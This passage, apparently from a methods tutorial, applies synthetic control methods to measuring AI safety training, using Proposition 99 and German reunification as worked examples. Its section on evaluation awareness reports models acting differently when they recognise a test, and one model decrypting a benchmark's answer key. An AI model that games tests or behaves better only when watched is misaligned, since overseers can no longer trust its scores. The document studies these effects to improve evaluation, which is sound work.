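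Developers also retire models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) handles this by calling dated versions of commercial models. When a developer withdrew one version during the experiment, the study ran both it and its successor and reported them separately. This overlap shows how much of a jump in the series comes from the replacement. If a model is already gone, the best option is to regrade its saved answers, which is a good reason to save full answers, not only scores. If nobody saved them, the researcher should leave a gap in the series.

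Finally, test questions leak into training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model gained about 1 percentage point on leaked questions it had seen four times, and 19 points on those seen 144 times. If leakage raises every developer's scores equally, a synthetic control removes its effect. But if the treated developer removes leaked questions from its training data in the same release that introduces the safety method, its score loses a boost that the donors keep. Private questions help, as does a second set written after the newest model's training data ends.

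A model can still uncover a benchmark's secret answers while taking the test. Heidari and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find an answer by searching the web, then worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on 2 of 1,266 problems and tried on 16 others.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

Many safety outcomes are percentages, which can't go below 0 or above 100. If a developer's model helps with 2% of harmful requests, no new method can lower that rate by 5 points. Heidari and colleagues faced this limit when they altered models' internal activity to reduce signs of test recognition. The average score was already so close to zero that a reduction would have been hard to see.

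One remedy is to use the log-odds of a rate $p$,

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which has no upper or lower limit. It is 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about −4.6 at 1%.

The choice of scale can change the conclusion. On AILuminate, OLMo 3's unsafe rate rose after DPO from 4.8% to 8.9% in the Instruct branch and from 13.8% to 18.2% in the Think branch. The two trends are nearly parallel in percentage points, with rises of 4.1 and 4.4, but clearly different in log-odds, where the Instruct rise is twice as large (0.66 versus 0.33).

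The scale also changes the synthetic control. If two donors with rates of 2% and 20% get equal weight, averaging the percentages gives 11%, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 6.7%. A treated developer at 8% would look 3 points better than its synthetic control on the percentage scale, but slightly worse on the log-odds scale. Log-odds make more sense if shared progress tends to cut every developer's odds by a similar proportion, and percentages make more sense if it tends to cut their rates by a similar number of points. Data from before the event may show which pattern fits better. The researcher should choose the scale before looking at results from after the event.

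When a test has become too easy, a harder test that can be run on all the archived models is a better solution than switching to log-odds. The log-odds of a 0% rate are minus infinity, so researchers commonly add half a response to each count. With 500 requests, going from no harmful answers to one then moves the log-odds from −6.9 to −5.8, while going from 250 to 251 moves them by only 0.008. A single odd answer could therefore dominate the estimate when the rate is near zero.

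### When models recognise the test

Results from a fixed test can still drift if newer models are better at recognising the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and training affects it. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, describe earlier work by the AI research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which compared two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The longer-trained model mentioned being in a test roughly twice as often. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that internal signs of recognition also grow with model size, following a power law, so larger releases would tend to shift the outcome even if nothing else changed.

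A model that recognizes a test can look safer than it is. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features that had become stronger during alignment training. When they suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Heidari and colleagues list other studies in which recognizing a test increased refusals or reduced covert actions, but one found little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. The size of this effect probably varies a lot between models and tests.

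A simple calculation shows what this does to a synthetic control. Let $r$ be the share of test requests that the model recognises, $h_T$ its rate of harmful help when it recognises a test, and $h_U$ its rate when it doesn't. The measured outcome is

$$Y = r\,h_T + (1-r)\,h_U.$$

Suppose that $h_T$ is 2% and $h_U$ is 10%, and that a new training method raises $r$ from 20% to 60% without changing $h_T$ or $h_U$. The measured outcome falls from 8.4% to 5.2%, but users still get harmful help 10% of the time because their requests don't look like tests.

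If recognition rose by the same amount at every developer, the donors would show a similar fall and the synthetic control could remove it. Here the method caused the rise, so the donors don't share it, and the resulting fall appears as a 3.2-point improvement in safety due to the method. A close match before the event doesn't prevent this error, because the distortion starts with the event. More requests or more donors wouldn't help either, because the estimate correctly measures the change in test scores, but those scores no longer track behaviour in use.

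Correcting for $r$ would require measuring it, and the available measures disagree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who relied on them would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which compares several measures, only 1 of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant.

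Examining the model's internal activity doesn't yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning it in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity, and none was reliable.

Rough bounds are still possible if recognizing a test never makes a model behave worse. The rate in use then lies between $Y$ and $Y/(1-r)$. In the invented case, the range is 8.4% to 10.5% before the method and 5.2% to 13.0% after it, so the data are compatible with no improvement. But the assumption may be false. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* finds that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its limits.

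A better remedy is to make the test resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that simulated deployments brought three measures of GPT-5.2's test recognition within 2.6 times their rates in real use, much closer than traditional tests did. Some recognition is harmless here because, as the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out, if the task itself makes a model suspect a test, it will do so in deployment too. Recognition is a problem when it comes from features that only the test has, such as an unrealistic environment. The strongest outcome for evaluating a safety training method would therefore come from real use. Without that data, the researcher should run both the traditional test and a realistic simulation on every archived model, and distrust an improvement that appears only on the traditional test.

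## Choose the comparison units

The researcher chooses the donor pool for a synthetic control, and software then weights the units in it. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (2020) warns that researchers have a lot of discretion in choosing the pool and that their choice can dramatically change the results.

A good donor was not exposed to the event or anything like it, and had no large shock of its own during the study. Its outcome responds to the same influences as the treated unit's, and it is similar enough to the treated unit that averaging doesn't hide large differences. Abadie adds that a shock disqualifies a donor only if it would not have affected the treated unit without the event. A recession that hits every state is no reason to drop any of them, because the synthetic control needs to reflect the recession's effect.

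### The pools for California and West Germany

For Proposition 99, Abadie and colleagues began with the other 49 states and the District of Columbia. They excluded four states that started statewide tobacco programmes between 1989 and 2000 (Massachusetts, Arizona, Oregon and Florida) and seven that raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more over the same years (Alaska, Hawaii, Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey, New York and Washington). They also excluded the District of Columbia, which left 38 donors.

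The 50-cent threshold keeps states with smaller tax rises in the pool. If those rises reduced smoking, synthetic California's cigarette consumption is too low and the study underestimates the effect of Proposition 99. The study ends in 2000 partly because many more states were adopting anti-tobacco measures by then, which would have shrunk the pool.

These exclusions may have removed good matches for California before 1989, because the states that later copied California may have been the ones where people were already turning against smoking. Abadie and colleagues report that their results held up when they put the discarded states back.

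The pool for German reunification is more disputed. In *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011) estimated how much the 1990 reunification reduced West Germany's GDP per head. They started with the 24 mostly rich countries that belonged to the OECD in 1990. They removed Luxembourg and Iceland because they were small and peculiar, and Turkey because it was much poorer than the rest. They also removed Finland and Sweden, which had financial crises in the early 1990s, and Ireland, which had a boom. This left West Germany and 17 donors. The later published version used 16 donors.

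Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that removing countries that did badly in the 1990s may exaggerate the cost of reunification. The 2011 paper has a partial answer. The excluded countries got zero weight when they were put back, so the estimated loss didn't depend on leaving them out. But donors also serve as placebos, and Finland and Sweden, if included, might have shown large "losses" too, which would make West Germany's look less unusual.

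The exclusions for California are easier to defend because they depend on states' tobacco policies, while Finland, Sweden and Ireland were excluded because of what happened to their economies, which is close to the outcome itself. A researcher can avoid some of this problem by writing down the exclusion rules before looking at post-event outcomes.

### Why a larger pool can be worse

Adding donors makes it easier to match the treated unit's history by luck. Suppose an irrelevant donor has a 5% chance of closely matching a short history. With 5 independent donors like this, the chance that at least one matches is 23%. With 40, it is 87%. The method can also mix donors, which makes a lucky match even easier. Abadie and colleagues derive an upper limit on the method's bias that rises with the number of donors and falls with the number of periods before the event. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*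 also warns against putting much trust in a close match over a short history.

Dissimilar donors cause another problem, even when the match isn't luck. In an invented example, a developer's model refuses 50% of harmful requests, and two donors' models refuse 10% and 90%. An equal mixture of the donors matches the developer exactly. If progress across the industry then raises every model's log-odds of refusing by 1, the developer's rate rises to 73%, while the donors' rates rise to 23% and 96%, which average 60%. The comparison shows a 13-point effect, although nothing happened to this developer in particular. This error is called interpolation bias. Donors that started at 45% and 55% would have averaged 73% after the change, so the comparison would have shown no effect. A longer history might have exposed the bias, because earlier progress would also have made the mixture's rate differ from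 the developer's.

Studies of small units can have thousands of donors. One study of a crime programme had 3,535 donors and 12 measurements from before the programme. For these cases, *ClusterSC* (2025) proposes using only a cluster of donors similar to the treated unit. It proves a tighter upper limit on the prediction error when the cluster is sufficiently smaller than the full donor pool.

A small pool may contain no good match, and with 15 donors the placebo test across units can't give a p-value below 1/16, or about 6%. Abadie also notes theoretical results in which a large pool helps, but those results require a long history too. AI developers have short histories, so ten well-chosen donors would probably be more useful than forty assorted ones.

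### When the event reaches the donors

With interference, the event affects some of the donors too. Let $\gamma_{jt}$ be its effect on donor $j$. Apart from the error in the match itself, the synthetic control then estimates

$$\hat\tau_{1t} = \tau_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j\,\gamma_{jt}.$$

The bias therefore depends on the donors' weights and on how strongly the event affected them, so a donor with zero weight adds no bias. If the event moved the donors in the same direction as the treated unit, the estimate is usually too small, and if it moved them in the opposite direction, the estimate is too large.

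Proposition 99 could have lowered or raised cigarette sales in the donor states. Anti-smoking sentiment may have spread from California to other states, and tobacco companies may have moved advertising money from other states to California. Both would have lowered smoking in the donor states and shrunk the estimated effect. Cross-border shopping would have raised donor sales and inflated the estimate. California had about 25 times Nevada's population in 1990, so if every Californian had bought one pack a year in Nevada, Nevada's sales per head would have risen by about 25 packs. Nevada makes up 23% of synthetic California, so synthetic California's sales per head would have risen by almost 6 packs, with no change in how much anyone smoked. Abadie and colleagues cite evidence that long distances to cheaper cigarettes kept such purchases low, and they argue that smuggling would have had to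 be massive to explain their result.

In the German study, the main worry is Austria, which has a weight of 0.42 in synthetic West Germany. Reunification may have diverted West German demand and investment from Austria to East Germany. If so, synthetic West Germany is poorer than it should be, and the estimated loss is a lower bound. For example, a \$500 loss per head in Austria would lower the estimate of West Germany's loss by 0.42 × \$500 = \$210 per head. This argument assumes that reunification hurt Austria's economy and that no other donor gained enough to offset the effect.

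Dropping Austria would remove this bias, but Austria is the most useful donor. This dilemma is common because the units most like the treated one are often its neighbours and trading partners.

### Correcting for an affected donor

Di Stefano and Mellace (2026), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, offer a way to keep such a donor. They build a synthetic West Germany with Austria in the pool, and a synthetic Austria with West Germany in the pool. West Germany gets a weight of 0.33 in synthetic Austria. Both estimates are contaminated, but the weights show by how much:

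$$\hat\tau_G = \tau_G - 0.42\,\tau_A, \qquad \hat\tau_A = \tau_A - 0.33\,\tau_G,$$

where $G$ is West Germany and $A$ is Austria. These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$\tau_G = \frac{\hat\tau_G + 0.42\,\hat\tau_A}{1 - 0.42 \times 0.33}.$$

The uncorrected estimates average −\$1,570 a year for West Germany and +\$304 for Austria. Putting them into the formula gives about −\$1,675 for West Germany, and the unrounded calculation gives −\$1,677. (The authors of the original study labelled these figures as 2002 dollars, but the *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method supplementary appendix* (2025) labels them as current dollars.)

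| Treatment of Austria | Average effect on West German GDP per head, 1990–2003 |
|---|---|
| Keep it, uncorrected | −\$1,570 |
| Drop it | −\$2,387 |
| Inclusive method | −\$1,677 |
| Simplified inclusive method | −\$1,394 |

Dropping Austria changes the estimate far more than correcting for it does. Dropping it also more than doubles the typical gap between West Germany and its synthetic control before reunification, from \$119 to \$261, so the worse match probably accounts for much of the extra estimated loss.

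The simplified method replaces Austria with a synthetic Austria made only from unaffected countries. It gives a smaller loss because it finds that reunification raised Austrian GDP by \$418 per head on average. Di Stefano and Mellace consider this increase implausible, and the synthetic Austria did poorly when they tested it on held-out years. Their preferred method finds a loss of \$254 in Austria, but they can't distinguish it from placebo variation. The lower-bound argument therefore still rests mostly on economic reasoning about trade and investment.

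The correction removes the contamination but magnifies any errors in the two matches, here by a factor of $1/(1 - 0.42 \times 0.33) = 1.16$. The factor grows as the two units get more weight in each other's matches. Di Stefano and Mellace suggest the full method when the factor is below about 1.25, and the simplified one when it is large and the affected donors can be matched well without the treated unit. They recommend dropping the affected donors instead if doing so barely worsens the match.

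All of this requires knowing which donors the event may have affected and having some it didn't affect. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) tests a way to find unaffected donors from the data. In simulations where the event had affected 80% of 1,000 donors, the procedure came close to the best possible result when outcomes were fairly stable. It did worse when the random variation in outcomes was as large as the spillover, which may well be the case for safety scores.

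### Rival developers as donors

AI developers are not well isolated from one another. Stanford researchers published DPO in 2023, Meta used it to train Llama 3 the next year, and it is now one of OLMo 3's training stages. Meta also trained a safety reward model partly on Anthropic's published comparisons of more and less harmful answers, according to its 2023 paper on Llama 2.

Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which is called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained the Alpaca model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on outputs from its own R1. These cases show several ways a rival could pick up some of a safety method's effect, but none of them measures how much.

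Suppose that a new method cuts one developer's rate of harmful help by 4 points, and that donors with half the total weight copy it and get the same benefit. The synthetic control falls by 2 points, so the estimated effect is only 2 points. In general, if copiers hold a share $c$ of the weight and the method works equally well for them,

$$\hat\tau = (1-c)\,\tau.$$

If everyone copies the method, the estimate is zero however well the method works. The estimate can have the wrong sign if the copiers benefit more than the inventor did, perhaps because their models were less safe to begin with. Copying makes the effect look too large only if the method makes the copiers' models less safe. The effect could also look too large if a rival loosens its own safeguards to attract users who dislike the new model's refusals.

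Distillation can make an unsuitable donor look like a good match. A rival that regularly trains on the treated developer's outputs will tend to have similar scores before the event, so it may get a large weight. After the event, training on those outputs may also give the rival some of the new method's effect. A researcher should therefore check the closest-matching donors most carefully for distillation.

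If an outside group publishes a new safety test and every developer trains its models to do better on it, the test affects the donors as well as the treated developer, so the donors should stay in the pool. But if the treated developer publishes the test along with its new method, the rivals' response is an effect of the event being studied.

Secrecy makes these problems harder to find, because a rival may use a safety method without disclosing it. That rival is then a treated unit in the donor pool, and researchers can't drop it or apply the inclusive method unless they know which developer it is.

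The researcher can still estimate how much undisclosed adoption would matter. Suppose that the estimated effect is −3 points and that developers with 40% of the weight might have adopted the method without saying so. The true effect is −3 points if none of them did, and −3/(1 − 0.4) = −5 points if all of them did and the method worked equally well for them. It lies between these values if the remaining donors are unaffected and the match is otherwise sound. The range no longer holds if a rival adopted the method before the treated developer released its model, for example after reading a paper about it, because the adoption then also affects the data used to choose the weights.

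Ending the study early can help, as it did for California. Rivals need time to notice a method, train with it and release a model, so their results are likely to be least affected in the first few months after the event. But the treated developer may release only one new model in that time.

### Donors inside the same company

The treated developer may still be updating an older model line with its previous safety training, and that line could be a donor. An archived model can't be one, because its score doesn't reflect progress since the event. An active older line shares the company's data, staff and graders, which makes it similar to the treated line but also easy to contaminate. For example, if the company uses the new model to write or filter the older line's training data, the new method can affect the older line even if no one decided to adopt it there.

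Sibling runs are usually the best donors for estimating the effect of a training change. The developer controls which runs get the change and can check their data for outputs from the treated model, whereas an outsider has to guess what rivals did. But a shared origin doesn't guarantee similarity, as OLMo 3's five reinforcement learning variants showed. The developer should choose siblings with similar objectives and data, and withhold the change from them until the study ends.

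Outsiders rarely have access to suitable siblings of a proprietary model, so they usually must rely on rival developers for comparison. For each donor, they should record the evidence that it did or didn't use the method being evaluated, the date of that evidence, and any known training on outputs from the treated developer's models. A donor with a large weight and no such evidence deserves more attention than several doubtful donors with weights near zero.

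## Compute the weights

The software chooses the weights that bring the weighted average of the donors closest to the treated unit on a set of characteristics from before the event, called predictors. The researcher chooses the predictors and how to judge the importance of each.

### The distance to minimise

A predictor should help forecast the outcome, and it must be unaffected by the event. The predictors usually include past values of the outcome. For Proposition 99, Abadie and colleagues used seven predictors: cigarette sales per head in 1975, 1980 and 1988, and 1980s averages of the cigarette price, income per head, beer consumption and the share of residents aged 15 to 24.

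Let $X_{h1}$ be the treated unit's value of predictor $h$, and let $X_{hj}$ be donor $j$'s. With $k$ predictors, the software chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{h=1}^{k} v_h \left( X_{h1} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j X_{hj} \right)^2, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1.$$

The bracket is the difference between the treated unit and the synthetic control on one predictor. The number $v_h$ sets how much that difference counts, and $V$ is the set of these numbers. Only their relative sizes matter. They also have to account for each predictor's scale, since recording a price in cents instead of dollars makes its squared difference 10,000 times as large. A simple choice is to divide each squared difference by the predictor's variance across units.

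*Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods* (Doudchenko and Imbens, 2016) distinguishes three restrictions: the weights can't be negative, they must sum to one, and the software can't add a constant to make up for a permanent difference in level. Some restriction is necessary when donors outnumber pre-treatment periods. California had 38 donors and only 19 years of earlier data, so infinitely many sets of unrestricted weights would match its past sales exactly.

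Requiring the weights to sum to one only makes sense if the outcome doesn't grow with the size of the unit. No average of smaller states could match the total number of cigarettes sold in California, which is one reason to use packs per head. Likewise, a study of AI developers should use the share of harmful requests that a model answers rather than the number.

### An example with three donors

Suppose developer A introduces a new safety training method after the fourth quarter, and developers B, C and D do not. The invented figures are the percentage of harmful requests that each developer's model answers:

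| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | 36 | 34 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| C | 20 | 22 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 12 |
| D | 30 | 25 | 27 | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| A | 32.0 | 29.6 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| Synthetic A | 32.0 | 29.6 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 20.2 |
| Effect | | | | | −7.0 | −8.0 |

The predictors here are the four rates before the event, all equally important. Because the weights sum to one, D's weight is $1 - w_B - w_C$, which leaves two unknowns. Matching A in the first two quarters requires

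$$10w_B - 10w_C = 2, \qquad 11w_B - 3w_C = 4.6.$$

The solution is $w_B = 0.5$ and $w_C = 0.3$, so $w_D = 0.2$. These weights also match A's rates in the third and fourth quarters, which was not guaranteed. Applying them to the donors' later rates gives the counterfactual, which for the fifth quarter is 0.5 × 28 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 22 = 22.6%. A's model answered 15.6%, so the estimated effect is −7.0 points.

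The average effect over the two quarters is −7.5 points. A's average rate fell from 28.3% to 13.9%, so a before-and-after comparison gives −14.4 points. This estimate is almost twice as large because it attributes to the method the progress that the other developers also made.

Difference-in-differences with equal weights on the donors gives −7.9. It comes close because A's rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.0 points above the donors' plain average in all four early quarters, so the parallel trends assumption nearly held.

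Real data never fit exactly. These data do only because A's early rates were made from the donors' rates. Suppose A's rates before the event had instead been 33, 29, 27 and 25. No weights reproduce all four rates. The best ones are 0.506, 0.276 and 0.218, which miss by 0.5 to 0.7 points each quarter and give effects of −7.2 and −8.2. The mismatch has little effect on the estimates here, but a worse one can bias them badly.

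### How much each predictor counts

In the example, every predictor was a past outcome and they all counted equally. When the list also includes prices or incomes, someone has to decide how much a mismatch on income matters compared with a mismatch on price. A researcher can set $V$ by judgement, but Abadie and colleagues let the data choose it. Each candidate $V$ produces its own set of weights, $w_j(V)$. They picked the $V$ whose weights best tracked the outcome before the event, by minimising

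$$\sum_{t=1}^{T_0} \left( Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j(V)\, Y_{jt} \right)^2.$$

So there are two searches, one inside the other. The inner search finds the best weights for a given $V$, and the outer search compares different values of $V$. For California, the result was this match:

| Predictor | California | Synthetic California |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette sales per head, 1975 (packs) | 127.10 | 126.99 |
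| Cigarette sales per head, 1980 (packs) | 120.20 | 120.43 |
| Cigarette sales per head, 1988 (packs) | 90.10 | 91.62 |
| Price per pack (cents) | 89.42 | 89.41 |
| Beer per head (gallons) | 24.28 | 24.20 |
| Residents aged 15–24 (%) | 17.40 | 17.40 |
| Income per head (logarithm) | 10.08 | 9.86 |

The match is very close on everything except income. A difference of 0.22 in logarithms means synthetic California was about 20% poorer than the real one. The outer search gave income almost no importance, because adding it to the other six predictors barely improved the fit to cigarette sales before 1989. This is reasonable as long as income didn't start to matter more in the 1990s, which we can't check with data from before 1989.

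Choosing $V$ this way uses the same years to set the weights and to judge them, so it can reward a $V$ that fits the noise in those years. Abadie describes an alternative that holds some years back:

1. Split the period before the event into an earlier training period and a later validation period.
2. For each candidate $V$, compute weights from the training period's predictors and measure how well they predict the outcome in the validation period.
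3. Keep a $V$ with a small prediction error.
4. Use that $V$ with predictors from the last years before the event to compute the final weights.

This procedure is flawed because many different values of $V$ can produce the same weights in the training period, for example when a single donor is so close to the treated unit that it gets all the weight. These values of $V$ have the same prediction error, so step 3 doesn't determine which one to use. But they may produce different final weights when applied to the new predictor values in step 4.

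Klößner, Kaul and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, found that this happened in the study of German reunification, where the results changed with the software package and even the order of the variables in the data file. The main estimate for West Germany changed little, but some placebo and robustness results changed a lot. Klößner and colleagues advise against the split and recommend choosing $V$ by the error over the whole period before the event. Becker, Klößner and Pfeifer, in *Cross-Validating Synthetic Controls*, propose a version of the split without this ambiguity.

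For AI developers, the split would often be impractical. Eight quarters of history would leave four for training and four for validation, perhaps with only two different models in each. It may be better to use past outcomes as the main predictors, add one or two others with a clear connection to the outcome, and show that the estimate changes little under several choices of $V$. Abadie warns against dropping the other predictors altogether, because only the match on past outcomes would then account for them.

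### Why most donors get no weight

Synthetic California consists of five states:

| State | Weight |
|---|---|
| Utah | 0.334 |
| Nevada | 0.234 |
| Montana | 0.199 |
| Colorado | 0.164 |
| Connecticut | 0.069 |

The other 33 states in the pool have a weight of zero. These zeros result from the constraints, not from a preset limit on the number of states. A drawing with two predictors shows why.

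We can plot each developer in the invented example as a point, with its first-quarter rate on the horizontal axis and its second-quarter rate on the vertical axis. B is at (40, 36), C at (20, 22) and D at (30, 25). Weighted averages of these three points can reach any point inside the triangle they form, but none outside it. With more donors, the reachable area is the convex hull, which is the area a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all the donors' points.

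Developer A, at (32, 29.6), is inside the triangle, so matching it requires some weight on all three donors. If the treated developer were at (32, 34) instead, it would be outside the triangle, beyond the edge that joins B and C. If both quarters count equally, the closest point in the triangle is on that edge, about 68% of the way from C to B. The weights are therefore about 0.68 for B, 0.32 for C and exactly zero for D, because any weight on D would move the average further from the target. If the closest point were a corner, the donor at that corner would get all the weight.

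More generally, if the treated unit lies outside the convex hull of the donors, then with $k$ predictors at most $k$ donors get positive weight, however many donors there are, unless the points line up in some special way. The California study used seven predictors, and five donors got positive weight.

The treated unit usually lies outside the convex hull of the comparison units, because each extra predictor is another variable on which it can be extreme. For example, West Germany had the lowest inflation in its sample before reunification, at 2.6% a year. Any weighted average of the other countries must be higher than that, and synthetic West Germany's inflation is 3.5%.

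A treated unit inside the hull can be more troublesome. If there are many donors, infinitely many sets of weights may match the unit perfectly, and the software may return a set that mixes donors very unlike it. An AI developer with three earlier scores and fifteen rivals could easily have this problem. Some modified estimators penalise weight on donors that differ from the treated unit.

Having few donors is useful because it makes the counterfactual easy to criticise. A third of synthetic California is Utah, whose large Mormon population smokes little. California's cigarette sales were well below the pool's average, so a good match required a state with low sales. A sceptic can ask whether smoking in Utah would have followed the same course as smoking in California, and look for evidence. If all 38 states had small weights, it would be hard to choose which to check first.

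The weights can change a lot with the specification, and they are not a ranking of similarity. The original study of West Germany gave Japan a weight of 0.16 and Italy zero. A tutorial, *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals*, used the same 16 donors with a different specification and gave Italy 0.19 and Japan zero. Austria and the United States had the largest weights both times.

### Regression weights and extrapolation

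A more traditional way to estimate the counterfactual is regression. The researcher would estimate how GDP after 1990 depended on the predictors among the donor countries, then apply that relationship to West Germany's predictors. This seems to involve no weights on countries at all, but Abadie and colleagues showed that the prediction is also a weighted sum of the donors' outcomes. The weights are

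$$W^{\text{reg}} = \bar X_0' \left( \bar X_0 \bar X_0' \right)^{-1} \bar X_1,$$

where $\bar X_1$ lists the treated unit's predictors, $\bar X_0$ lists the donors' predictors with one column per donor, and each has an extra row of ones for the regression's intercept. Multiplying by $\bar X_0$ gives $\bar X_0 W^{\text{reg}} = \bar X_1$, so the regression weights match every predictor exactly. They match the row of ones too, which means that they sum to one. But nothing stops them from being negative or larger than one.

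Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), in *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum*, list both sets of weights for West Germany:

| Country | Synthetic control | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| United States | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Japan | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Switzerland | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Netherlands | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Australia | 0 | 0.12 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 0.12 |
| Denmark | 0 | 0.08 |
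| United Kingdom | 0 | 0.06 |
| France | 0 | 0.04 |
| Norway | 0 | 0.04 |
| Belgium | 0 | 0.00 |
| Spain | 0 | −0.01 |
| Italy | 0 | −0.05 |
| Portugal | 0 | −0.08 |
| Greece | 0 | −0.09 |

Greece's weight of −0.09 means that if Greek GDP per head had been \$1,000 higher after 1990, the regression would have put West Germany's counterfactual GDP per head \$90 lower. It is hard to think of an economic reason for that. The negative weights arise because the regression must match West Germany's inflation exactly, and it can only reach 2.6% by subtracting countries with higher inflation.

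This is extrapolation, a prediction for a unit outside the range of the donors. It assumes that the straight-line relationship found among the donors continues beyond them, and it can produce impossible percentages. Suppose a developer's model answers 5% of harmful requests while two donors' models answer 10% and 20%. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 match the developer exactly, since 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 5. If the donors' rates then fall to 4% and 14%, the predicted rate for the developer is 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 14 = −1%.

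Synthetic control would put all the weight on the 10% donor. That is a poor match too, but the 5-point gap is visible before the event, so the researcher has reason not to trust the comparison. The regression fits perfectly, so the problem doesn't show in the fit, and researchers rarely compute the regression's weights.

For West Germany, there was little need to extrapolate. *Erratum* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025) gives corrected figures for average GDP per head in the 1980s of \$15,809 for West Germany, \$15,802 for its synthetic control and \$15,038 for the donors' population-weighted average. The synthetic control also matches West Germany almost exactly on trade, schooling, investment and industry, and differs clearly only on inflation. Adjusting GDP for inflation first barely changes the weights, with Japan's going from 0.16 to 0.15. Francis finds that the estimated effect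 is more sensitive than the weights to changes in the GDP series.

Doudchenko and Imbens think that researchers should consider each restriction on its merits instead of imposing them all as a matter of routine. Even if two donors' outcomes both rise and fall with the treated unit's, the best forecast may subtract some of one from the other, so negative weights can improve predictions. They can also make them noisier. If each donor's score has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the weighted sum has noise of

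$$\sigma \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

If each donor's score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.62σ with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 1.58σ with weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Non-negative weights seem the better default for AI developers, who have short histories and noisy scores.

### Publish the weights before the results

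The calculation uses only data from before the event, so a researcher can choose the donors, predictors and weights without knowing how these choices will change the estimated effect. Abadie suggests publishing the weights before the later outcomes exist, or even before the event happens, much as researchers register analysis plans before a randomised trial.

In the invented example, leaving out donor C changes the average effect from −7.5 to −8.3, and leaving out donor B changes it to −6.1. Someone who had seen these results could find a respectable reason to exclude whichever donor's inclusion made the estimate less welcome. If the researcher had published the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at the end of the fourth quarter, anyone could have computed the counterfactual rates of 22.6% and 20.2% as soon as the donors' new scores came in.

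The published plan would also need to fix the outcome, the test questions, the grader and the length of the study, since each leaves room for the same kind of choice. It should cover what happens if a donor adopts the method or withdraws its model. For example, the researcher could commit to dropping that donor and recomputing the weights from the original data.

Timing is harder for a developer that studies its own method. It tests a model many times before release, so its staff may know roughly what the result will be by the release date. To be as blind as an outsider, they would have to publish the synthetic control weights before they first evaluate the new model.

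## Judge the fit before the event

After choosing the weights, the researcher checks how closely the synthetic control followed the treated unit before the event. The usual measure is the root mean squared prediction error (RMSPE), the typical size of the gap between the two:

$$\text{RMSPE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\left(Y_{1t}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}\right)^2}.$$

For Proposition 99, Abadie and colleagues report an average squared gap of about 3 over 1970–1988, so the RMSPE is about 1.7 packs. That is small compared with annual sales of at least 90 packs and an estimated effect of almost 20. But a small RMSPE is reassuring only if whatever produced the match continues after the event.

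### The linear factor model

Abadie and colleagues justify the method with a model of the outcome without the event:

$$Y^N_{jt} = \delta_t + \theta_t Z_j + \lambda_t \mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt}.$$

Suppose the units are AI developers and the outcome is the rate of harmful help. $\delta_t$ is a change that affects every developer equally. $Z_j$ holds developer $j$'s observed characteristics, and $\theta_t$ is the effect of those characteristics in period $t$. The factors $\lambda_t$ are shared influences that nobody measures directly, such as the spread of a new technique for teaching models to refuse. The loadings $\mu_j$ measure how strongly developer $j$ responds to each factor. $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is noise, such as the quirks of one training run.

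Difference-in-differences is the special case in which $\lambda_t$ never changes.

If the weights matched both $Z_1$ and $\mu_1$, the estimate would be unbiased. Nobody can observe $\mu_1$, so the researcher matches past outcomes instead. When the weights match $Z_1$, the gap before the event is

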